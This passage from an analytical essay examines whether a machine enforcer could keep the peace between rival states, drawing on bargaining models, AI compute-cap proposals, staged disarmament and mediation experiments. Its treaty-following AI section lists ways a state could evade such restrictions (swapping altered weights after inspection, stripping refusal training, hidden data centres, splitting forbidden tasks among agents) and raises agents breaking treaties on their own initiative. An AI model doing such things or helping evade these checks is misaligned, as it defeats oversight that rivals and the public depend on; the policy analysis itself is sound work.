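Even disputes over shrines sometimes end in compromise. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, counts Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979 as successes, and elsewhere concludes from the Mecca case that governments should work with religious authorities who can interpret the law of the site. But Dumper describes a senior cleric in Jerusalem who had despaired of his counterparts and concluded that clergy were an obstacle. Whichever view is right, believers are unlikely to accept a machine as an interpreter of sacred law.

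Other surveys suggest that the public will accept more than talk of indivisibility implies. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022 to rank possible peace deals. Each deal kept or changed the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, including settlements, Jerusalem and access to holy sites, giving 256 combinations. On average, both peoples preferred 55 of these to the status quo. But the interviews took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and the method assumes that people will trade one issue against another, which those with sacred values refuse to do. The deals also left Jerusalem's Old City undivided, so the survey did not test whether people would accept splitting the most fiercely disputed ground.

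Goddard traces indivisibility to the negotiations themselves. According to *Uncommon Ground* (2006), politicians choose arguments that will win them support, but some arguments leave each side unable to recognise the other's claim as legitimate. A leader who has told the nation that a province is its birthright can hardly toss a coin for it, because doing so would treat the rival's claim as equally good. The leader might lose office for agreeing to the toss, even if the result were perfectly enforced.

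Powell agrees that it is worth asking why states bargain harder over some issues than others, but answers that hard bargaining doesn't remove the deals both sides would prefer to war. Goddard's account also offers some hope, since claims that people have constructed might be open to change. But Monica Duffy Toft, as Sosis reports, sees no good reason to think that socially constructed indivisibility is easier to undo than the natural kind. An enforcer might do the most good early, if a credible offer of a binding settlement reached leaders before they committed themselves in public.

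### Goals that consist in a rival's loss

The coin toss is better than war because war destroys something that both sides value. Spite reduces this advantage. Suppose each side subtracts half of its rival's gains from its own. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each side, and war is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The coin toss is still better, but by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

Spite also makes the toss harder to enforce. The loser now suffers from the winner's success as well as its own failure, so its payoff is −0.5. Fighting would raise that to 0.2, so the penalty for fighting must exceed 0.7 instead of 0.4.

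If each side minds its rival's gains more than it values its own, war becomes the better outcome for both. Suppose each side subtracts one and a half times its rival's gain from its own. An even split is then worth −0.25 to each, and war is worth −0.2. A powerful enough machine might still keep the peace between two such states, but neither would have reason to authorise it.

Supporters of an enforcer reply that such goals are rare. Two states that want the same throne have opposed goals, but each still loses by fighting, so the lottery works for them. A state that seems spiteful may also be afraid, objecting to its rival's gains because it expects the rival to use them for later threats. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, classes this as a commitment problem, and an enforcer that prevented the later threats would remove the objection. Outsiders can't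 easily tell spite from fear, since a spiteful government would probably also say it was afraid.

### Why permanent terms are harder to agree

States can usually choose among many agreements for the machine to enforce, but they disagree about which is best. Fearon argues that good enforcement can make this disagreement worse, because the longer an agreement will bind, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms.

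In Fearon's model, two states would both accept either of two deals, but they prefer different ones. Each waits for the other to give in, and pays for every year without a deal. If they expect that neither deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If both deals would hold, the difference between them is a prize worth waiting for. Let x be A's yearly share under the deal it prefers and y its share under the deal B prefers. Let c_A and c_B be what a year without a deal costs each side, and r the rate at which both discount the future. Unless someone gives in at once, the average wait is

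(x − y) / (r × [1 + c_A + c_B − (x − y)])

Suppose A and B want to set up a machine enforcer that will produce benefits worth 1 a year, and each has drafted a rule book. A's draft gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and B's draft does the reverse. Each side loses 0.1 for every year of delay, and both discount the future by 5% a year. If the machine will enforce the chosen rules perfectly and forever, the average delay is 0.2/0.05, or four years.

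Suppose the enforcer is unreliable, with a 15% chance each year that the terms break down and the two sides have to bargain again. An advantage won today lasts only until the next breakdown, so the formula adds the breakdown rate to r, and the average wait falls to one year.

| Terms on offer | Average wait for agreement |
|---|---|
| 15% yearly chance of breakdown | 1 year |
| 5% yearly chance of breakdown | 2 years |
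| Permanent | 4 years |
| Permanent, with drafts further apart (0.7 and 0.3) | 10 years |
| Permanent, with each year of delay costing each side 0.9 | 1.5 years |

Under an unreliable enforcer, the rivals have to renegotiate repeatedly, and after about 25 years they would have spent as much time in stand-offs as they would have spent waiting under a perfect one. But the perfect enforcer leaves them no better off on average, because the longer wait cancels the entire benefit of better enforcement. In a stand-off of this kind, each side does equally well by waiting or by giving in, so on average it can expect only what the worse draft would give it, 0.4 a year, however reliable the enforcer is.

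The fourth row matters because a machine might also make the drafts differ more. When states must police a deal themselves, lopsided terms tend to fail because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. An enforcer could hold that side to the terms, so both sides could hope for a larger share.

These figures describe the most wasteful outcome. One side may instead give in immediately, and real negotiators can usually propose something between the two drafts. Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer once many compromises are possible. In such models, states that know everything about each other typically agree at once. When their knowledge is incomplete, a state may still hold out to prove that it can tolerate delay.

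The Cold War offers some support for the idea. In 1955 John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to tire first. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites had made an agreement much easier to monitor, but the two sides still argued over which missiles to count and how many each could keep.

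The same thing happens in trade talks, where governments expect to have to honour what they sign. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. The next big deadline, in the Uruguay Round, had less effect because Congress could extend it.

Fearon presents these cases as a preliminary check, not a test, because a government's patience is hard to measure. Selection bias is also a problem, because historians mostly study negotiations that became serious, and states seldom negotiate seriously unless they think they can enforce the result. Disputes over terms will therefore look more important than fear of cheating, even if that fear prevented many other negotiations from starting.

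In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) sees similar behaviour among the nuclear powers today. A government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand something in return, such as concessions over Ukraine, and better inspection technology would not change that.

### What the rule book would have to settle

Rivals negotiating over a machine enforcer would have much reason to hold out for better terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when China and the members of NATO should relax an agreed cap on the computing power used to train AI systems. Finke assumes that they cannot switch off each other's AI projects. A machine that could do so would make each of the following choices more important.

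Any limit favours some countries over others. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that models would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. The country with the better algorithms would get more out of the same allowance. The United States would presumably want rules that preserve its lead, and China rules that leave room to catch up, and a machine could apply either set impartially.

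The definition of a breach is just as contentious. Inspectors can measure computing power, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A ban on systems that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks would address the danger more directly, but a determined developer could evade any existing test for those abilities. Each government will prefer the definition that restricts its rival's projects more than its own. An impartial judge can settle factual disputes, such as whether a laboratory exceeded a cap, but only after the parties agree on what the cap covers.

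Rivals must also decide who can change the rules. If every party has to consent, a party that benefits from the old rules can block any change. If a majority is enough, the machine may enforce terms on a state that voted against them. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap and the signatories would approve them, though approval might require only a chosen group of states. States would then have reason to hold out for a place in that group.

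Treaties cannot foresee every change in circumstances, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally does not let a state leave because of an unforeseen one unless the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks one likely case is a country outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A machine that applied the text literally might go on restraining them while the outsider moved ahead. If it had discretion to lift the limits, it would in effect be making law, and the rivals would then bargain over how to train it.

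The terms for ending the agreement are the hardest to write. None of the treaties Finke surveys specifies the conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Most deal instead with early withdrawal by one state. Several, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk. North Korea used that clause in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it has left. People can leave such a question open for decades, but an automatic enforcer would have to treat North Korea as either bound or not bound.

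| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Finke's assessment |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | Easy to verify and has good precedents, but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed |
| Extraordinary events | Leaves states the most freedom, but is hard to verify |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | The best guide to the danger, but has little precedent |
| No condition at all | Easy to verify, but takes away the most freedom |

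Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

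*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. This draft treaty has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. A state that withdraws gives up its right to AI infrastructure and must help the others confirm that it can no longer build dangerous systems. If it then attempts dangerous AI work, the remaining parties may take action against it.

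The two designs fail in different ways. A rising state could sign Finke's agreement, wait until it was strong, and then leave lawfully, which is what its declining rival fears. The draft treaty prevents this, but governments could hardly ever escape its terms, so on Fearon's argument they would bargain much harder over them.

### Why control of the enforcer is hard to share

Control of overwhelming force is much harder for rivals to divide than territory or money. Fearon argues that in a civil war, a faction that gains control of the state can destroy its opponents, leaving nobody to punish it for breaking a power-sharing agreement. The factions therefore cannot trust a promise to share power, which makes state power indivisible in practice.

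A machine with a monopoly of force would present the same problem, even if it worked perfectly and nobody had tampered with it. Suppose states A and B each hold a key, and the machine can act only when both agree. Neither will turn its key to punish itself, so the machine cannot enforce anything against either of them. If one key is enough, either state could order an attack on the other. If a third state, C, also holds a key and any two keys are enough, C decides every dispute between A and B, and they will fight over who C should be.

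If nobody could override the machine's rules, the rivals would not have to agree on who holds the keys. But the rules would then be permanent, which would give the rivals the most reason to hold out for terms they prefer. They also could not settle control with a coin toss, because the loser would have to be held to the result, and the only enforcer would be the machine whose control was at stake.

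A power to stop things is easier to share than a power to command. Finke mentions proposals in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. All the signatories can hold this power in full at once. But any of them could use it for blackmail, and it only works on things that need a key.

### Ways round the deadlock

Money can often settle a dispute over rules. If the parties choose A's draft and A pays B 0.1 a year, both end up with 0.5 and neither has a reason to hold out. An enforcer would help because B could rely on the payments continuing. The parties would still have to agree on the amount, but they could adjust it in small steps instead of choosing between two fixed drafts. Where the dispute involves a sacred value, the surveys by Ginges and colleagues suggest that an apology or an act of recognition would work better than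 money, and that money could do harm.

A sunset clause (a fixed date on which the agreement ends) reduces what each side can win by waiting. In the example with two drafts, reopening the terms every five years would cut the average wait from four years to less than one. But it also brings back the power-shift problem. In the earlier two-period example, A refrained from attacking a rising B only because B would still have to give it 0.4 in the second period. If the treaty lapses before then, A loses that assurance and attacks at once. Sunset clauses therefore suit rivals whose relative strength is stable, which is not the case in an AI race. Finke adds that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last months preparing to restart.

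Narrowing the enforcer's mandate lowers the stakes without setting an end date. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. They then settled for banning only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, which Kennedy saw as less than he wanted but better than nothing. An enforcer might likewise start with one type of weapon or one demilitarised zone. But the rivals might then compete in whatever the mandate leaves out, or fight over something outside the machine's authority.

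Random choice may work better for rules than for indivisible prizes. If A and B toss a coin between the two drafts, each can expect 0.5 a year, compared with 0.4 from a stand-off. The loser still gets 0.4 a year, so it has little to gain by reopening the dispute, and the result needs hardly any enforcement, whereas the loser of a toss for an indivisible prize gets nothing and has to be kept from fighting. However, each side would be tempted to submit the most extreme draft its rival would still prefer to no agreement, so they would first have to agree on how far apart the drafts could be.

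## Theory: when a rival would consent, and designs that need less trust

Two rivals could agree on every line of a rule book and still refuse to switch the machine on, because each must judge whether it will apply the rules or serve the other side. Suppose a faithful enforcer would give A 0.5, one that B had captured would give A nothing, and war would give A 0.4. If A puts the chance that the machine is faithful at q, it joins only if

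0.5q + 0 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.4

so q must be at least 0.8. If war were worth only 0.2 to A, 0.4 would be enough. This is the participation condition, the requirement that each side expect at least as much from joining as from staying out. It sets no fixed standard of reliability, because the trust A needs depends on what A has to lose.

| What A gets by staying out | What A gets if B captures the machine | Trust A needs |
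|---|---|---|
| War worth 0.4 | Nothing | 80% |
| War worth 0.2 | Nothing | 40% |
| Armed peace worth 0.45 | Nothing | 90% |
| War worth 0.4 | −0.5, because B also overthrows A's government | 90% |
| War worth 0.4 | 0.3, because A has kept its own weapons | 50% |

Rivals in a stable armed peace need more trust to consent to a machine enforcer than rivals on the brink of war do. A government may therefore seriously consider one only when little time is left to build it.

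### Separate fears of capture

Suppose the machine is honest. Each government knows that it has not tampered with the machine, but can't rule out that the other has. If each puts the chance of capture by its rival at 30%, each expects 0.35 from joining, so it prefers a war worth 0.4. Together they expect 0.7 from an arrangement that would actually give them 1. This is an information problem about the enforcer itself, and the governments can't solve it by telling each other what they know, because a government that had tampered would give the same assurances.

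Better terms can sometimes make up for suspicion. If war is worth w_A and w_B to the two sides, and q_A and q_B are their levels of trust, some division satisfies both only if

w_A/q_A + w_B/q_B ≤ 1

If B trusts the machine completely and A gives it a 70% chance of being faithful, A needs a share of about 0.57, and B can accept the remaining 0.43. If both give it a 70% chance, each needs about 0.57, so no division satisfies both.

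A might also hope to capture the machine. If A thought it and B were equally likely to succeed, its average return would again be 0.5, so it would join, but mainly because it had a good chance of cheating. The government most confident in its hackers could be the most eager to sign, which should worry the other governments.

### Arming the enforcer

An enforcer without weapons cannot punish a state, and giving it weapons is itself a power shift. The closest formal work may be Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013), a study of when fighting results as governments in weak states either accommodate an armed opposition or try to disarm it. With a machine enforcer, both rivals would instead have to disarm in favour of a third party.

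Suppose A and B each start with 100 units of weapons, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the force in the fight. Each transfers x units to the machine. An honest machine defends whichever side is attacked, so B would attack with 100 − x units against a combined 100 + x. If B controls the machine, B would attack with 100 + x units against 100 − x. After each side has transferred 20 units, B's chance of winning is 40% if the machine is honest and 60% if B controls it. Each further unit that both sides transfer lowers B's chance by half a percentage point in the first case and raises it by the same amount in the second.

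Now suppose A joined in good faith, but finds signs of tampering during the transfer and lowers its trust to 50%. Completing the transfer is worth 0.25 to A. If A attacks instead, the machine will fight for B whether it is honest or captured, so war is worth 0.4 − x/200 to A. At 20 units, war is worth 0.3, so A attacks. Beyond 30 units, war is worth less than 0.25, so A would complete the transfer despite distrusting the machine. The trust A needs to continue starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point with each unit.

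The transfer is therefore most likely to cause a war early on, when a state that loses confidence still has most of its army. If B has captured the machine, B does best to hide this until later.

Refusing to join doesn't normally start a war, since the machine then stays unarmed. But other states might arm it without A's consent. A would then have to choose between fighting now, for a payoff of 0.4, and facing a much stronger machine later. If A's trust in the machine were below 80% and A expected to be too weak to resist later, it would attack.

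### What staged transfer leaves exposed

A gradual transfer limits how much either side risks at once. Suppose A gives up some weapons before B does, while the enforcer is still too weak to help. Suppose also that B would attack if its chance of winning rose above 60%, which happens once A gives up more than a third of its arsenal. After B matches the cut, A can again safely give up a third of what remains. Ten such rounds would leave each side with less than 2% of its original weapons.

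The states could not disarm completely in any number of rounds, because the first to give up its last weapon would face a rival certain to win. Only an enforcer with its own forces could protect a state during that final step. The example also assumes that war stays equally destructive as arsenals shrink. If it became less destructive, the safe steps would become smaller.

The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) proposed a similar sequence. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would cut their main categories of weapons by 30% in three yearly steps. They would halve what was left in the second stage and eliminate the rest in the third, apart from forces for internal order. States would place weapons in internationally supervised depots before destroying them. A United Nations Peace Force would begin in the second stage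 and be strong enough by the end of the third to keep the peace in a disarmed world. Inspection would expand gradually, perhaps zone by zone, so a country would not have to reveal everything while its rival was still heavily armed.

In the example, a one-sided cut of 10% would raise the rival's chance of winning only to about 53%, which is safe, but halving the remaining weapons in one unmatched step would raise it to an unsafe 67%. Deciding who would command the final force is harder. *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) left that open, and even allowed for a distrustful political body that appointed generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

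The order of the steps can matter as much as their size. Under the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, according to an account published by the IAEA, the United States would have handed over its technical knowledge first, then its nuclear plants and materials, and finally its weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign staff early for a worldwide inventory of uranium. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, also wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no government could veto, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the bomb first and enforcement measures afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets reasoned that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

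Each government wanted the other to be exposed first. The opening steps were also mostly disclosures, which nobody can reverse. If the agreement collapsed, a state might recover weapons from a depot, but its rival would still know how to build a reactor and where the first state's uranium was. A better sequence would begin with steps that a state could reverse.

### Whether the strongest side would join

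Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. A would refuse an enforcer that imposed equal shares even if it trusted the machine completely. If the shares matched the odds of winning, at 0.8 and 0.2, A would have to be at least 87.5% confident in the machine to consent, and B only 50%. Raising A's share to 0.875 would lower A's threshold to 80% and raise B's to the same level. The weaker side can therefore win the stronger side's consent at a lower level of trust, but only by accepting a share smaller than its odds of winning.

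The usual reply is that a state that is strong today may not be strong tomorrow. Suppose that outside the agreement each side gets what it could win by force in each period, and that A is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker side in each future period. Staying out is worth 0.7 to A now and 0.4 on average in later periods. Under a perfectly trusted enforcer that gave equal shares, A would lose 0.2 now and gain 0.1 per period afterwards, so it would break even after two more periods. With 90% trust, A would lose 0.25 now and gain only 0.05 per period, so it would need five.

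This reply fails if A can make today's advantage permanent. If A could win now and keep the prize, war would be worth 0.7 in every period, and fear of decline would be a reason to attack. Uncertainty about future rank is a better argument for joining when neither side can permanently defeat the other, or when nobody yet knows who will lead. A government that already expects to win the AI race would find this argument much less persuasive.

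### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

All these problems are less severe if no central body has military force. A state that keeps its own army may still be worse off if an agreement fails, but it isn't helpless. In the first table, getting 0.3 instead of 0 from a failed agreement lowered the trust A needs from 80% to 50%.

One such design puts the restraint inside each state's own AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except where an order, or a step towards carrying it out, would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant clauses, interpret them and, if the text was unclear, consult the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty. It would refuse to act if it estimated that the chance of a breach exceeded an agreed limit. Under a ban on attacking power grids, for example, an agent could help defend its own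 country's grid but would refuse to plant malicious code in a rival's.

The proposal responds to a problem that AI may create. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press, which makes it harder for a government to cheat. An AI agent loyal only to its government would do neither. It might also break a treaty on its own initiative because that seemed useful to its government, and the rival would have trouble telling whether the government had ordered it. Treaty-following agents would restore some of the obstacles to cheating.

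Rivals could check the agents instead of watching everything the government did, which might ease the transparency–security trade-off. They could compare a running model's weights with those of an approved version, or require agents to connect to a certified server that randomly audited their legal judgements. They could also monitor electricity use for signs of computation that the agents' visible reasoning did not explain. How well anyone can check present systems is an empirical question, but even a perfect examination of an approved model would not show that the government was using it.

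A state could swap in an altered copy after the inspection. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can, with few resources, undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. A state could also run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre or through a private company. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that large data centres would be hard to hide, which would limit the scale of evasion more than prevent it. Or the state could divide a forbidden operation among many agents so that each part looked lawful.

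Building a successor model without the restriction may be the easiest way to evade it. The treaty could require AI systems that help develop new models to pass the restriction on, but enforcing that might mean giving those systems extensive access and authority. Governments might refuse to grant this, and the access would be dangerous if the systems had goals of their own.

Agents on opposite sides might also each read the same clause in their own government's favour. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests having an independent tribunal of human judges settle what the clause means. The judges would need no weapons, but the rivals would still have to agree on whom to appoint.

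This design addresses commitment problems when a government needs AI agents to break its commitment. If an attack requires AI systems to plan it and control the drones, their refusal could prevent it. Like Delaney's safeguard, the restraint would keep pace with a power shift driven by AI if every new model inherited it. It would not stop a government that could order soldiers to attack instead, and it would not penalize a government that replaced its agents. It also does not reveal a rival's strength or settle who should own an indivisible stake.

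### A leader that limits its own power

Patell and Guest consider the problem from the strongest side's position, looking for ways the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI gave it the means to do so.

In the model, a leader can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose the leader would lose 0.3 if its rival launched a preventive war. An aggressive leader would gain 0.8 by using a decisive advantage against its rival, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. If paying a fee would persuade the rival not to attack, the restrained leader would pay up to 0.3. The aggressive leader would pay up to 1.1, because avoiding war would also let it exploit its advantage later. The aggressive leader would therefore pay any fee the restrained one would, so the payment wouldn't show the rival which kind of leader it faced.

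A penalty that the leader incurs only if it breaks its promise is more useful. Once that penalty exceeds 0.8, even an aggressive leader prefers to keep the promise, and a restrained one never incurs the penalty. Damage to a country's reputation is one such penalty, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state that had outgrown its rivals might not care what they thought.

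An escrow would provide a more concrete penalty. The leader would place money or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. It could recover a simple deposit on the agreed date and attack the next day, so Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a country outside American control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the leader kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke it. The deposit would need to grow with the leader's economy, and the leader might take it back by force. If the leader had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to exceed about 1.07 instead of 0.8.

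Foreclosure guarantees would remove the option of attacking. The leader would build AI systems that lacked the most dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when their operator asked. The rival would need to believe that every known system had these limits and that no secret system existed. Even then, a model that could not design weapons might make scientific discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons. Banning that research would give up much of the technology's value.

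A guarantee must also hold for the next generation of AI. Delaney's rule against building unrestricted successors would help, but it would make a faulty model harder for developers to correct, and it could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

Weapons that can fire only after an attack are more speculative still. They would have to determine who struck first, and both sides would have reasons to deceive their sensors. Each state might argue for a trigger condition that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile that shut down on entering a particular country's airspace would only have to detect its own location, which is easier to check. Automatic switches could also cut power to the leader's own military data centres if it struck first, though false alarms would be as dangerous as with self-enforcing chips.

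Patell and Guest also identify a "type shift" problem, in which new leaders take office or existing leaders are changed by holding power. A president's sincere promise may be worthless under the next president. Stronger oversight by Congress might help, but that depends on how the law is worded. One American bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An automated first strike might fall outside that definition.

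Partial reassurance can be enough to keep the rival from attacking. Suppose the rival counts its own destruction as a loss of 1 and a preventive war as a loss of 0.3. It then attacks if it thinks its chance of destruction is above 30%. It sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it. The overall risk is about 34%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last estimate to 70%, the risk falls to about 29% and the rival does not attack.

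Restraint is meant to solve the commitment problem that a growing lead creates, and it may reduce uncertainty about the leader's intentions. But it covers only threats to a rival's survival. A restrained leader could still fight over a disputed island or use its strength to demand better terms. Neither side would learn more about the other's hidden forces.

### Promises written in readable code

Rivals could also commit through programs that read each other, like the devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004, and a stable pair of such programs is called a program equilibrium.

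In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that defecting means arming, which costs 0.05, and that if only one side arms, 0.15 of the prize shifts to that side. The first number in each cell is A's return and the second is B's.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.60 |
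| A arms | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.45 |

If they choose separately, both arm and each gets 0.45. Suppose instead that each submits a program that arms unless the other side's program is identical to it. Then neither side arms, and each gets 0.5. If B submits anything else, A's program arms, and B can get at most 0.45. The same holds for A, so neither has a reason to switch. Nobody needs to punish a cheat afterwards, because each program's choice already depends on what the other side submitted.

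The example is fragile because a harmless difference in wording would make both sides arm, although later versions tolerate more variation. Two programs that always arm are also stable, since neither side could gain by changing its own program.

Modern AI may also be too opaque for this. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, compares the task to predicting an animal's behaviour from its nerve cells, which researchers still largely cannot do even for a worm with only 302 nerve cells. A system might also arrange something elsewhere that would let it cheat, and only then become readable.

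Leskelä suggests that several parties could jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether their commitments were sincere. No party could easily bias it in secret while the others were watching. It would not need to punish anyone, so rivals might accept it more readily than an armed enforcer. However, it would have to remain much more capable than the systems it judged, and the computing power might cost more than the agreements were worth. A cheaper arrangement would use existing trust. If A could verify C's systems and C could verify B's, A and B might make commitments through C.

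Simpler devices already exist in finance. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues discuss cryptographic systems that coordinate trading algorithms without a central enforcer, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. They also use these systems to illustrate the security problems such commitments face. A cryptographic contract can transfer a digital asset automatically, but it cannot control physical weapons such as tanks.

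Readable programs would help states with commitment problems where the program controls the action, such as whether a data centre runs a forbidden computation. With the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, they could also help with some information problems. But a state that grew stronger could disconnect the program and give orders directly to its army, so a power shift remains dangerous unless something else stops the state from doing this.

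### Threats that machines make credible

Devices that make promises believable can also lock in demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe conflict between AI systems, has studied this danger. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either AI can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor can back down.

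Suppose A and B can each lock in a demand for 0.58 of a prize or stay flexible. Two flexible sides split the prize evenly. A flexible side gives way to a locked one and takes 0.42, while two locked sides fight and get 0.4 each. If neither can see the other's choice and both follow the same strategy, the equilibrium is for each to lock in its demand 80% of the time. War then breaks out in 64% of disputes, although a peaceful split was always available. If war were worth only 0.2 to each side, they would lock in their demands 27% of the time and fight in about 7% of disputes. Real systems might do better or worse, because they may not settle into an equilibrium. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that they would.

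Readable code can also expose a side willing to compromise. One program in DiGiovanni's model demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A side might protect itself by refusing to look at its rival's commitments, because a demand it never sees cannot influence it. If both sides do this, they may again commit to demands that cannot both be met.

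DiGiovanni proposes reducing the damage from failed bargaining without settling who should get what. Two sides could bargain as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if they failed. In the base case, each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. The loser would still have a real army, so it would need the same restraint as the loser of a coin toss. Making failure less harmful also tempts both sides to demand more, so DiGiovanni considers requiring each side to make the same demands it would make if its rival had refused to take part.

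Extortion is a more direct use of commitment. Suppose B threatens to destroy 0.3 of what A has unless A gives B 0.2. B would lose 0.05 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so A has good reason to ignore it. If a machine will carry out the threat automatically, A does better by handing over the 0.2. An enforcer that upheld every commitment would make such threats work, and Leskelä hopes that the parties could forbid a shared arbitrator to certify them. Patell and Guest raise the related concern that if the United States could bind itself reliably, its rivals might try to coerce it into binding concessions.

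Leskelä sees the effort of verification as some protection against threats. Parties to a complex agreement will help check each other's commitments because both expect to gain, but the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. Crude devices are the exception. A sensor wired to a weapon may be too simple to carry out a detailed treaty but simple enough for the target to understand without help. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. A state can build such a device without an arbitrator's certification or a rival's consent.

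## Laboratory experiments with people

The models described so far assume that rivals calculate exactly and expect their opponents to do the same. Experimenters have had people play several of these games and paid them according to how well they did. Casella and colleagues came closest to testing a trusted machine when they had a computer run the confidential mediation scheme for pairs of students.

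### A computer as mediator

Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions of 12 people each, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, the software paired players at random, showed each player privately whether they were strong or weak, and gave the pair 100 points to divide. Fighting had the same results as in the worked case of the confidential mediator, including shrinking the prize to 70 points. In six sessions half of the players were strong, and in the other six a third were.

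Every group played 20 rounds in which opponents sent messages directly to each other, 20 in which they sent them to the computer, and 30 in which the students took turns as mediator. The computer's rules stayed on a screen in the room, so everyone knew when it would recommend a split and when it would not. The computer could not enforce anything, and either player could reject its proposal and fight.

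Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with their opponents, but this did not lead to more peace. When half of the players were strong, weak players admitted weakness in 57% of their messages to the computer and 31% of their messages to opponents. When a third were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%.

| Share of pairs that avoided conflict | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
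|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 57% | 49% |
| Computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Best possible result with the computer, in theory | 87% | 78% |

One reason is the fragility that the theory predicted. When half of the players are strong, any lying makes fighting better for a strong player than accepting an even split. Honest strong players rejected more than a third of the even splits they were offered. Given how often weak players lied, strictly rational players would have rejected all of them, so there was more peace than the theory predicts at that level of honesty.

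The computer's rules also allow many equilibria, stable patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Some involve complete honesty and others almost none, and the rules do not steer players towards the most peaceful one.

The students were not simply confused. When half the players were strong, 93% of students lost less than 5% of their possible earnings through mistakes in the strong role, and 64% did in the weak role. Errors that cost the individual almost nothing still caused many conflicts. This is a problem for anyone designing such a machine, because people have little reason to correct mistakes that barely hurt them.

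When only a third of players were strong, the scheme did not have to hide anyone's strength, so it should have been more robust. Players still kept the peace far less often than was theoretically possible. Many strong players claimed to be weak or stayed silent, then rejected the computer's offer. They lost nothing on average by doing this, because they could win as much by fighting a weak opponent as the computer would have given them. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight, and a government might want the same.

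The human mediators had trouble withdrawing. In the sessions where half the players were strong, they withdrew 36% of the time when both players reported strength, compared with 50% for the computer. Weak players were also less honest with the human mediators than with the computer. But these mediators were untrained students with no published rules and no reputation to protect, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a machine would perform relative to an experienced diplomat.

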